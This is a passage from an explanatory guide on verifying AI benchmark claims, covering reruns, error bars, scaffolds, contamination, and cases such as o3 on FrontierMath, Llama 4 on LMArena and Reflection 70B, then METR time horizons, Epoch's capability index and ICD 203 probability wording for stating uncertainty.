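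The tester then reports the score with error bars, the cost, the number of attempts and what happened to any runs that failed. The score can depend heavily on how failed runs are counted. In April 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests reasoning with visual puzzles, ran OpenAI's o3 at its "high" effort setting and got answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 82 per cent accuracy on those 37. If the other 63 count as failures, the score is 30 per cent. The answers that came back first were more often correct, so neither figure is a fair estimate, and the foundation kept the result off its leaderboard.

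The whole process usually takes METR at least one to two weeks per model, and METR can't cover every release. In August 2026, its page still listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without an estimate.

### Why an honest rerun can give a different score

A repeat test may not use quite the same model that the company tested. For open-weight models, the host can matter as much as the version. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes hosts that cut answers short. It also describes one that never received the effort setting when Epoch went through a reseller, so OpenAI's gpt-oss model scored the same at low, medium and high effort. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports a comparison by Artificial Analysis that averaged 32 runs for each host and still found surprising gaps between hosts.

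A company may also have used more computing power for each answer than its customers can. On ARC Prize's first set of puzzles, an early version of o3 scored 76 per cent with a limited computing budget and 88 per cent when the foundation lifted the limit.

The scaffold often matters most. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Epoch found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) points out that many scores rose when Epoch improved its own setup for this test in February 2026, although the models had not changed. Anyone who compared old scores with new ones would have mistaken the effect of the new setup for progress in the models.

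Testers may use different questions under the same benchmark name. OpenAI ran o3 on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solves 70 per cent of those 477, its score on the full set could be from 67 to 71 per cent.

That leaves chance. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of 198 graduate-level science questions. Suppose a model gets 77 per cent of them right in one run. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error, is

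√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

The usual 95 per cent range is about two standard errors either way, so here it runs from 71 to 83 per cent. When Epoch tried different prompts and settings on one model, it got averages between 74 and 80 per cent and could not rule out that the differences were due to chance.

The 3 points reflect chance in both which questions the test includes and how the model answers on a given run. Suppose the model always gets 120 of the questions right, always gets 12 wrong and has an even chance on the other 66. Its score will then vary by about 2 points from run to run, and averaging 16 runs reduces that to half a point. The choice of questions adds another 2 points of uncertainty about the model's general ability, which rerunning the test can't reduce. But that choice can't explain a gap between two testers' scores if both use the same 198 questions.

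This affects how to read the most reassuring evidence about companies' honesty. Epoch AI compared its own measurements with the GPQA Diamond scores that eight companies had announced or endorsed. For GPT-5, OpenAI announced 85.7 per cent and Epoch measured 84.5. None of the eight gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

The comparison is evidence against large exaggerations, at least on this test. It is worse at detecting small ones, because Epoch judged each gap against an error of 2 to 3 points, which appears to include chance variation from the choice of questions. Six of the eight company scores were higher than Epoch's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. Some companies may be publishing the best of several runs, but these figures can't establish that, because chance alone would make six or more of the eight higher about one time in seven.

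### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI had developed with funding from OpenAI. No earlier model had passed 2 per cent. Outsiders couldn't run the test because o3 was not yet on sale.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. According to Crouse (2025), *OpenAI's o3*, Epoch published its own findings on 18 April. Its score for the model was about 10 per cent. The gap between that score and OpenAI's is roughly four standard errors, so chance can't account for it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing, or an earlier set of 180 problems where Epoch used 290.

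OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public o3 was also a different model from the one in the December demonstration, and that customers could not buy the level of computing used in that demonstration. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

OpenAI's announcement had given two scores for o3, one of 10 per cent or less and one of at least 25, as someone from Epoch noted in a comment on the blog post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Most people remembered the higher one. OpenAI had also announced a higher score for the smaller o3-mini than Epoch measured, 32 per cent against 11. OpenAI's December claim was probably true of a model and a compute budget that the public never got. ARC Prize now calls the December model "o3-preview"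 to distinguish it from the released o3.

### Llama 4 and the best of 27 entries

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and advertised its second place on the Arena leaderboard, then called LMArena. Meta disclosed in the small print that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version". Within about a day, researchers who had downloaded the public model noticed that the leaderboard version wrote much longer answers and used a lot of emojis. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests so that people could compare for themselves, said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and tightened its rules. Within about a week of the release, it had also tested the public version, which came 32nd.

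Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that it had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Yet Epoch's GPQA Diamond score for the same model was within 3 points of Meta's. Anyone who trusted Meta's figures because of that test would have been badly wrong about the leaderboard.

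Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues described a less visible problem in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the launch, and that companies could choose which results to publish.

Picking the best of many entries raises a score even if they are all equally good. If 27 equally good variants each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. That is about half the gap between first and 22nd place in the November 2026 ranking. LMArena disputed parts of the study, and this error shrinks as a released model collects new votes. But the variants are unlikely to be equally good. A company that enters 27 of them can learn what voters like, such as a friendly tone, and new votes will not correct for that.

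### Reflection 70B

Outsiders took two days to find a discrepancy between the announced performance of Reflection 70B, an open-weight model, and their own test results. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the writing start-up HyperWrite, announced the model and said that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested", according to Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*. By 7 September Artificial Analysis had run the model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. OODA Loop's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B’s performance questioned, accused of ‘fraud’* quotes Artificial Analysis's finding that Reflection scored the same as Meta's Llama 3 70B and significantly lower than Llama 3.1 70B, the newer model that HyperWrite said it had started from.

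The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that Shumer said something had gone wrong when the team uploaded the weights. He also offered a version hosted by his side, whose answers sometimes identified it as Anthropic's Claude. VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B’s performance questioned, accused of ‘fraud’* reports that Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied training data, said he couldn't explain those answers and conceded that nobody had yet reproduced the scores he had given Shumer.

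Shumer apologised five days after the announcement. Chaudhary later released the model files with a post-mortem and attributed two of the mathematics scores to a bug in the evaluation code. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* covers the post-mortem. Access to the weights made a quick check possible.

### GPT-6 Astra's changing scores

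OpenAI changed several figures in its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Forlini worked out the changes from copies in the Internet Archive, much as an investigator would with an edited web page. Astra's listed hallucination rate, meaning how often it states falsehoods, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back to 4.2. The listed score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath dropped from 87.8 to 78 per cent and then rose to 83.

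The second change looks dramatic because this tier has only 41 private problems. The three percentages match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. OpenAI said that results vary by a few points with the version, scaffold and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Some changes went against OpenAI's interest, such as higher scores for two Anthropic models on a healthcare test. The edits fit a rushed launch at least as well as an attempt to mislead. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, had the more serious complaint that OpenAI's technical document did not give the number of items in the hallucination test, which is needed to calculate error bars.

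The scaffold, or set of tools, made a far bigger difference than the edits. In the ARC Prize Foundation's assessment on the newest ARC puzzles, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63 per cent with the standard set.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

All of this assumes that the answer key is right. About 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU contain errors, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), so a model that wasn't trained on the answer key can't score much above 93 per cent. A higher score would be a warning sign that it was. Epoch AI (2025) found that success on OSWorld, a test of how well models operate a computer, often depends on how a model interprets ambiguous instructions, and that the test itself changes over time.

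The largest correction began on 11 May 2026, when Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), published on 12 June, lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, together 42 per cent of the original 350. Scores rose on the corrected set, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

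OpenAI's 25 per cent for o3 and Epoch's 10 per cent therefore both came from a set with many faulty problems. The errors may have distorted forecasts too. In 2025 Epoch pooled 127 runs by various models and found that, together, they had solved 57 per cent of the problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* predicted that more attempts would probably not take the total past 70 per cent. Wrong answers in the key may partly explain that limit, because a model that solves one of the affected problems correctly gets no credit however often it tries.

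Contamination has the opposite effect. It occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or answers, so that a high score partly reflects memory. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the December 2024 version of o3 had trained on 75 per cent of the dataset for the first ARC puzzles, although the announced scores came from non-public puzzles. An agent with web access can also look up the questions during the test, so testers keep lists of banned websites.

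Testers can look for contamination by keeping some questions secret from the company. When Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro on FrontierMath's hardest tier, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems, and Epoch held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved eight problems over two runs, including five that OpenAI had not seen. The model therefore solved a quarter of the secret problems and about a tenth of the others. Contamination would produce the opposite pattern, though eight solved problems are limited evidence.

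A newer test avoids both problems by using questions that nobody has answered, so there is no answer key to leak. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and gave every model a budget of $300 per problem. Bloom runs the website that the mistaken GPT-5 claim of 2025 relied on. Models must write their proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3 per cent. The test reveals little about weaker models, since most will score zero, and it still depends on people to translate each problem into Lean correctly.

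### What it would take to check Amazon's Ergo results

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 65.4 per cent on one of the company's own coding tests, compared with 58.6 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of the other open-weight models, and 85.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The tasks come from Amazon's businesses, and the company kept the task data out of training. Amazon believes this makes the tasks the most objective measure of how Ergo will perform for customers.

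The argument is somewhat persuasive, given how much trouble there has been with public tests. Rohit Prasad, an Amazon executive, had earlier called for tests that are "completely held out". Heath, in *Amazon’s anti-benchmark AI bet*, thought this view was convenient for a company whose flagship model had ranked 79th on LMArena.

Usually outsiders have the test and lack the model. With Ergo they can download the model but would still need several things from Amazon:

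- the tasks, or a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, and the total number
- the programs that mark the answers
- the scaffold, limits and effort setting for every model, because Amazon ran its rivals too
- the transcripts, including those of failed runs
- the exact version of Ergo, with the number format in which Amazon ran it

The last item is not trivial. Two days after the release, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine hosts for the model, with different number formats and limits on text length from 262,000 to 1.05 million tokens. Cost would not be an obstacle. Amazon puts the average at $1.41 per task, so 500 tasks would cost about $700.

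Amazon marks which of its figures come from independent leaderboards, and it includes tests on which Ergo loses. Ergo beats the other open-weight models on all three of Amazon's internal tests but on only one of the nine public ones, and Kimi leads on the other eight. Kimi's developer may have tuned it for public tests, or its training data may have included some of the questions. In either case, Amazon's hidden tasks would give the truer picture. But Amazon's tasks may also happen to suit Amazon's model. New coding tasks that neither company had seen would help to show which explanation is right.

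An outside ranking appeared within days. EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) places Ergo fourth among open models on an index of agent tasks and 32nd overall. The ranking is useful to customers, but it can't confirm the 65.4 per cent because it comes from a different test.

### What two matching results prove

Open-source investigators also repeat each other's work. To find out where someone filmed a video, they compare the buildings, hills and road signs in it with maps and satellite images. If two investigators working separately identify the same street corner, they are very probably right, because two people who had each made a mistake would rarely choose the same wrong corner out of millions. The exception is when both start from the same false clue, such as a caption that names the wrong town.

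Two people who rerun a benchmark use the same questions and answer key, and often the same scaffold. If the key is wrong for 7 per cent of the questions, both would give a model that knew every correct answer a score of about 93 per cent, and their agreement wouldn't reveal the error. Their agreement is good evidence that the company didn't invent its figure or rely on one lucky run and, if they tested the public version of the model, that customers can get the same performance. But their results would agree just as closely if the model had memorised the questions.

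Two runs of a test can produce the same score from different correct answers. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of its two runs on FrontierMath's hardest tier, but it solved only four of them both times, for a total of eight different problems. Epoch AI found this by comparing the runs problem by problem, as anyone who repeats a test should.

The nearest equivalent to a second investigator is a second test of the same skill, with new questions written by people who have not seen the first set. It costs much more than a rerun, because experts have to write the questions and check the answers. But the two tests are unlikely to share the same faulty questions, and a model that has memorised the first set has no advantage on the second.

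## Measuring the trend and stating the uncertainty

Even a well-checked benchmark score describes only one model at one time. To measure how fast AI is improving, monitors have to put models from different years on one scale, and single benchmarks are bad at this. GPT-4 would score near zero on a test hard enough for GPT-6 Astra, and Astra would get almost full marks on a test that suited GPT-4. METR instead measures tasks in hours of human work, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Both methods depend on assumptions that can change how fast progress appears to be.

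### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first times people on each task. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. These professionals have about five years' relevant experience on average. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people typically attempt each task. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate.

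Each model then attempts the same tasks several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time a person needs. The fitting program finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed results most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. The steepness of the curve is *β*. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that one kind of problem doesn't dominate the result.

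Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a *β* of 0.8, with logarithms to base 2. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the difference between the logarithms is −2, and

p = 1 / (1 + exp(1.6)) ≈ 0.17, or 17 per cent.

On the same curve, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 1.2 hours. An 80 per cent success rate is odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing that by 0.8 gives 1.73, the number of doublings by which the task must be shorter than four hours.

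The gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons can be wider in practice. Figures in METR's March note on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026) imply that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes.

A model with a 50 per cent success rate may still succeed every time at some tasks and fail every time at others. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

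The hours measure how difficult the task is for people, not how long the agent works, which is usually several times less. They are based on how long a skilled outsider would take. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer.

### From horizons to a doubling time

To find the trend, METR plots the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. Exponential growth looks like a straight line on such a chart, and the slope gives the doubling time. The first version, in March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019.

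The result depends on which tasks are in the set. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a revised set, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which raised the implied yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5 and fell by 57 per cent for one version of GPT-4. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The two estimates also use slightly different lists of models, but most of the change comes from improving the test without a fixed rule for choosing tasks.

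The 95 per cent interval for the newer figure is 107 to 161 days. METR gets such intervals by bootstrapping. It many times draws a new set of tasks at random from the real one, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve to each set. The middle 95 per cent of the resulting estimates form the interval. The interval shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks and attempts happened to be in the sample. It doesn't account for mistakes that affect all the tasks, such as timing people who are unusually slow.

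### What happens when the hard tasks run out

After METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, its time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the model having nearly exhausted the task set. The set had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

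To place the 50 per cent point accurately, the program needs plenty of tasks that the model mostly solves and plenty that it mostly fails. The set had few tasks that were too hard for Opus 4.6, which solved all but five of the 19 longest at least once. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours comes from extending the curve beyond the data, to more than twice the length of the longest task. When a random draw leaves out a few of the tasks that the model failed, the curve stays high for longer and the estimate can jump by tens of hours.

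Results on short tasks then start to affect the estimate for long ones. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. A steep curve predicts near-certain success on easy tasks, so a few careless failures there force the program to fit a shallower curve, which falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length. Removing those failures allowed the program to fit a steeper curve.

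A few tasks can matter just as much. About 15 per cent of the tasks are public, and when METR left those out, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40 per cent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few machine learning problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the problems.

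Adding hard tasks narrows the uncertainty interval. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate when METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But such tasks are expensive to write and even more so to time. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31, and by May 2026 it was warning readers that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

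### The November 2026 update

METR responded by adding tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports the results.

On tasks with a checkable answer, the exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in *The Information* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of these tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. This roughly fits the older estimates. If the best horizon was 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have been about 46 hours when OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September. This agreement is only weak support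 because the 12-hour figure was so uncertain.

Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design AI evaluations that its own researchers could use, and the staff who scored the designs found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have improved, though. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

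Training is one likely reason for the difference. Companies improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and a program rewards the good ones. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. The 3.6-month figure therefore describes the kind of work that companies can most easily train their models to do. METR has too few judgement tasks to estimate a doubling time for them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who helped re-examine the GPT-4 prime number test, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

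The new set also has a weakness at its long end, because most of its human times are estimates. Cotra also questions whether "a month-long task" means much. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, but a month-long software project usually splits into parts that different people can do at the same time. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, an agent that can reliably do a week's work might be able to complete much larger projects, and horizons of months or years would be a poor measure of its limits.

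### A reanalysis of the human times

On 29 November, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) published an outside check of METR's trend, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. It focuses on the human times, which METR treats as exact although they come from a few attempts, or from an estimate where nobody succeeded. AI wrote nearly all the code for the reanalysis, which is public, so others can check it.

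The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. If the people METR timed differed from typical experts by as much as one professional usually differs from another, that alone would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Another variation included people's failed attempts, since someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task probably takes longer than that. This raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. METR had left failed attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

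METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so if all the human times are 2.3 times too long, every point is too high by the same distance and the slope of the trend line does not change.

An error that grows with task length, however, changes the measured doubling time. Suppose METR's one-hour tasks really take an hour, but its 16-hour tasks take only eight. METR would then count four doublings between them when there were only three, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 4.8. METR pointed out in its March note that when estimates are noisy, the longest ones are often overestimates, which is a reason to suspect an error in this direction. Correcting for this noise might cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 per cent, though METR stresses how uncertain that adjustment is.

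The opposite error is also possible. If the people who attempted the hardest tasks were the strongest engineers, their times would be too short and the real growth would be faster than METR estimated. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data, and has asked METR for it. The doubling time is therefore robust to errors that affect all tasks alike, but less robust to errors in the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

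### Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI's index needs no human times. It starts with the scores that models have already received on many benchmarks and assumes that each score follows this rule:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The method is a version of item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A program finds the values that best fit all the scores at once.

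The index can compare two models that have not taken the same test. For example, if *α* is 1 throughout and model A scores 88 per cent on an old test and 50 per cent on a new one, the formula places it 2 units above the old test and level with the new one. The new test is therefore 2 units harder. If model B has taken only the new test and scores 73 per cent, it is 1 unit above model A, and the index would predict a score of about 95 per cent for it on the old test. Epoch can link models across years in this way, as long as enough of them share some tests.

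The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is that the units have no outside meaning. A reader can picture four hours of human work, but not an index value. GPT-5's value went from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch changed the scale, and it makes no sense to call a model with a value of 165 "10 per cent more capable" than GPT-5.

Epoch AI has also looked for acceleration in several measures of progress. It found acceleration in three, which concentrate on programming and mathematics. It found none in another, WeirdML V2, but it could easily have missed a change because it had only about a year of data from before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's November results show the same pattern, though the two organisations' findings are not wholly independent, since both depend on tasks that a program can mark.

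### Gregory Lewis's objection about the scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no chart can show how fast AI capability is growing, because nobody has a scale for it with equal intervals. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 20 to 30, but if one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, nobody would conclude that the first is 50 per cent better at mathematics. The scores only put the pupils in order. Lewis thinks AI measurements are usually good enough to put models in order, but words like "exponential", "accelerating" and "a big leap" require a scale with equal intervals.

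In METR's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours and Opus 4.6 had one of 12. If capability is proportional to hours, the improvement between these two models, released two and a half months apart, was larger than all earlier progress in AI. If capability is proportional to the logarithm of hours, the improvement was 1.2 doublings, compared with 6.5 between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Epoch's index rises in roughly a straight line while METR's hours curve steeply upwards, and Lewis regards the two charts as essentially the same picture with different vertical axes.

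Epoch's formula doesn't solve the problem, because which gaps count as equal depends on the formula. On every benchmark, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent counts as the same gain as a rise from 50 to 73. Another curve might fit the scores just as well and give different gaps. Test makers also write questions that are difficult but not impossible for current models. If AI progress slowed and new benchmarks began to separate models more finely, scores could keep rising as before. The formula can be used to distinguish this from real progress only on the assumption that all benchmarks have the same shape of curve.

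Nguyen and Fithian offer some evidence for Lewis's view. They used METR's data to estimate how the difficulty of a task for AI varies with the time it takes a human, rather than assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line against the logarithm elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a series of models improved steadily, its horizon would seem to jump as it passed through the 2-to-30-minute range. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour by early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from the time scale.

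The first of two good replies is that hours of human labour are a real quantity with a true zero, and employers pay for them. METR can defend its chart as measuring how much work agents can take over, even if it doesn't measure intelligence. A METR researcher who co-wrote the original paper takes roughly this position in a later note for METR, and adds that the long-run slope always mattered more than any one model's horizon. But the researcher warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that can be automated.

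The second reply is that many practical questions can be answered using only the order of the models. One example is when a model will first have a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a month. Stretching or squeezing the vertical axis of METR's chart would not change that date, as long as the models stayed in the same order. The choice of axis does matter for extending the trend, because a straight line on one axis is a curve on another. METR chose the logarithm of hours because an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to 2025 much better than the alternatives it tried. That is a reasonable basis for forecasting the next year or so.

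Lewis is right, then, that "AI capability has grown tenfold in a year" has no clear meaning. A speaker can instead say that the tasks models complete half the time have become ten times longer, which is clear as long as they specify which tasks.

### Ramez Naam's comparison with work inside the companies

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a more practical objection, based on data OpenAI and Google have published on how often their models succeed at the work employees actually give them. According to Faisal's summary of Naam's figures, the horizon at an 80 per cent success rate is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment. Extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. For *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI improves itself within a few years,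 the ratios are 114 for Google and 111 for OpenAI.

The numbers Naam compares aren't the same quantity. Naam gets the longer horizons by converting a model's value on Epoch's index to a METR horizon, not from METR's own measurements, so any error in the conversion becomes part of the ratio. The ratio also depends on the choice of model. When Naam uses the estimated frontier on 1 September instead of matching the models, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours and the ratio for OpenAI rises from 33 to 133.

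The tasks also differ, because METR's come with complete instructions and a program that marks the result, while an employee's request may depend on last week's meeting. METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. It has also found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks. A ratio of 33 or 41 between two kinds of work is therefore no reason to think that METR measured its own kind wrongly. In some collections of tasks, the time a task takes may not be the right measure of its difficulty. OpenAI found that the price of freelance software jobs, which should reflect the hours involved, did not correlate with a model's success rate.

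Critics have also asked Naam about impossible tasks, which can greatly reduce the 80 per cent horizon. Suppose the model from the earlier example, with its 4-hour horizon, fails 15 per cent of requests whatever their length, perhaps because it lacks a password or the request is too vague, while its skill at the rest is unchanged. To succeed at 80 per cent of all requests, it must succeed at 94 per cent of the possible ones. On the same curve, its 80 per cent horizon falls from 1.2 hours to about 22 minutes. If 20 per cent of requests are impossible, no task is short enough and the horizon is zero.

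Most of this doesn't undermine Naam's main conclusion. A manager who read METR's chart and expected an agent to handle a day's ordinary work unsupervised would be badly disappointed, whatever caused the failures, because even a missing password is a real obstacle. OpenAI itself has said that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, and METR has never advised anyone to delegate all tasks shorter than the horizon.

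The claim about growth is harder to answer. According to Faisal, Naam found that the gap had roughly tripled since June. A constant difference between two kinds of task would leave the ratio unchanged, so the increase suggests that agents are improving more slowly at everyday work. But employees probably give better agents harder and vaguer work, which would hold the internal success rate down even as the agents improved. A company could separate these explanations by saving a sample of June's requests and giving them to October's model, but outsiders can't run this test for it.

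### Probability words and confidence in ICD 203

Intelligence analysts have long had trouble stating this kind of uncertainty in words. In 1951 a US estimate described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, had meant a probability of about 65 per cent. He later asked the colleagues who had agreed the wording what probability they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

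US agencies now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, usually called ICD 203. The 2015 version ties each expression to a range:

| Expression | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
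| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something will happen or is true. Confidence depends on the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement, including how much source material the analyst has and how good it is. An analyst might give a 50 per cent chance of heads to both a fair coin and a badly bent coin that nobody has tossed, but should have high confidence in the first figure and low confidence in the second. To prevent confusion, the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that a release is likely" breaks this rule, because a reader can't tell whether "high" applies to the confidence or the likelihood.

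AI monitors need the distinction even more than most analysts do, because the definition of a time horizon includes a probability. The 50 per cent in "50 per cent horizon" is the model's success rate on tasks of a certain length, not a measure of how sure METR is of that length.

### Rewriting a headline

"AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work" is the first half of Faisal's headline, and it is typical of how people describe METR's results. The second half adds that AI still fails a test of judgement, which is more care than many headlines take. But "can" hides the success rate, and "human work" suggests any job. Assuming that the week refers to METR's usual 50 per cent horizon, a version that followed ICD 203 might read:

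> The best AI models have a roughly even chance of completing a self-contained software task that would take a skilled newcomer about a week, if a program can check the result. The length of such tasks has very likely doubled at least every six months since 2023. Confidence in the one-week figure is low, because most of the human completion times are estimates. Confidence in the growth rate is moderate, because the rate changes little when analysts treat those times differently but depends on which tasks are included.

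"Very likely" fits the growth rate because METR's January interval ended at 161 days, well short of six months, and the November figure is even shorter. "Almost certain" would be too strong because the interval doesn't account for errors in the long tasks.

Because confidence in the first figure is low, success at a week's work could be anything from "unlikely" to "likely" in the directive's terms. A model with the curve from the earlier example would succeed at week-long tasks 28 per cent of the time if the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter than a week, and 72 per cent of the time if it were 2.3 times longer.

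## Estimating chips, power and training compute from public traces

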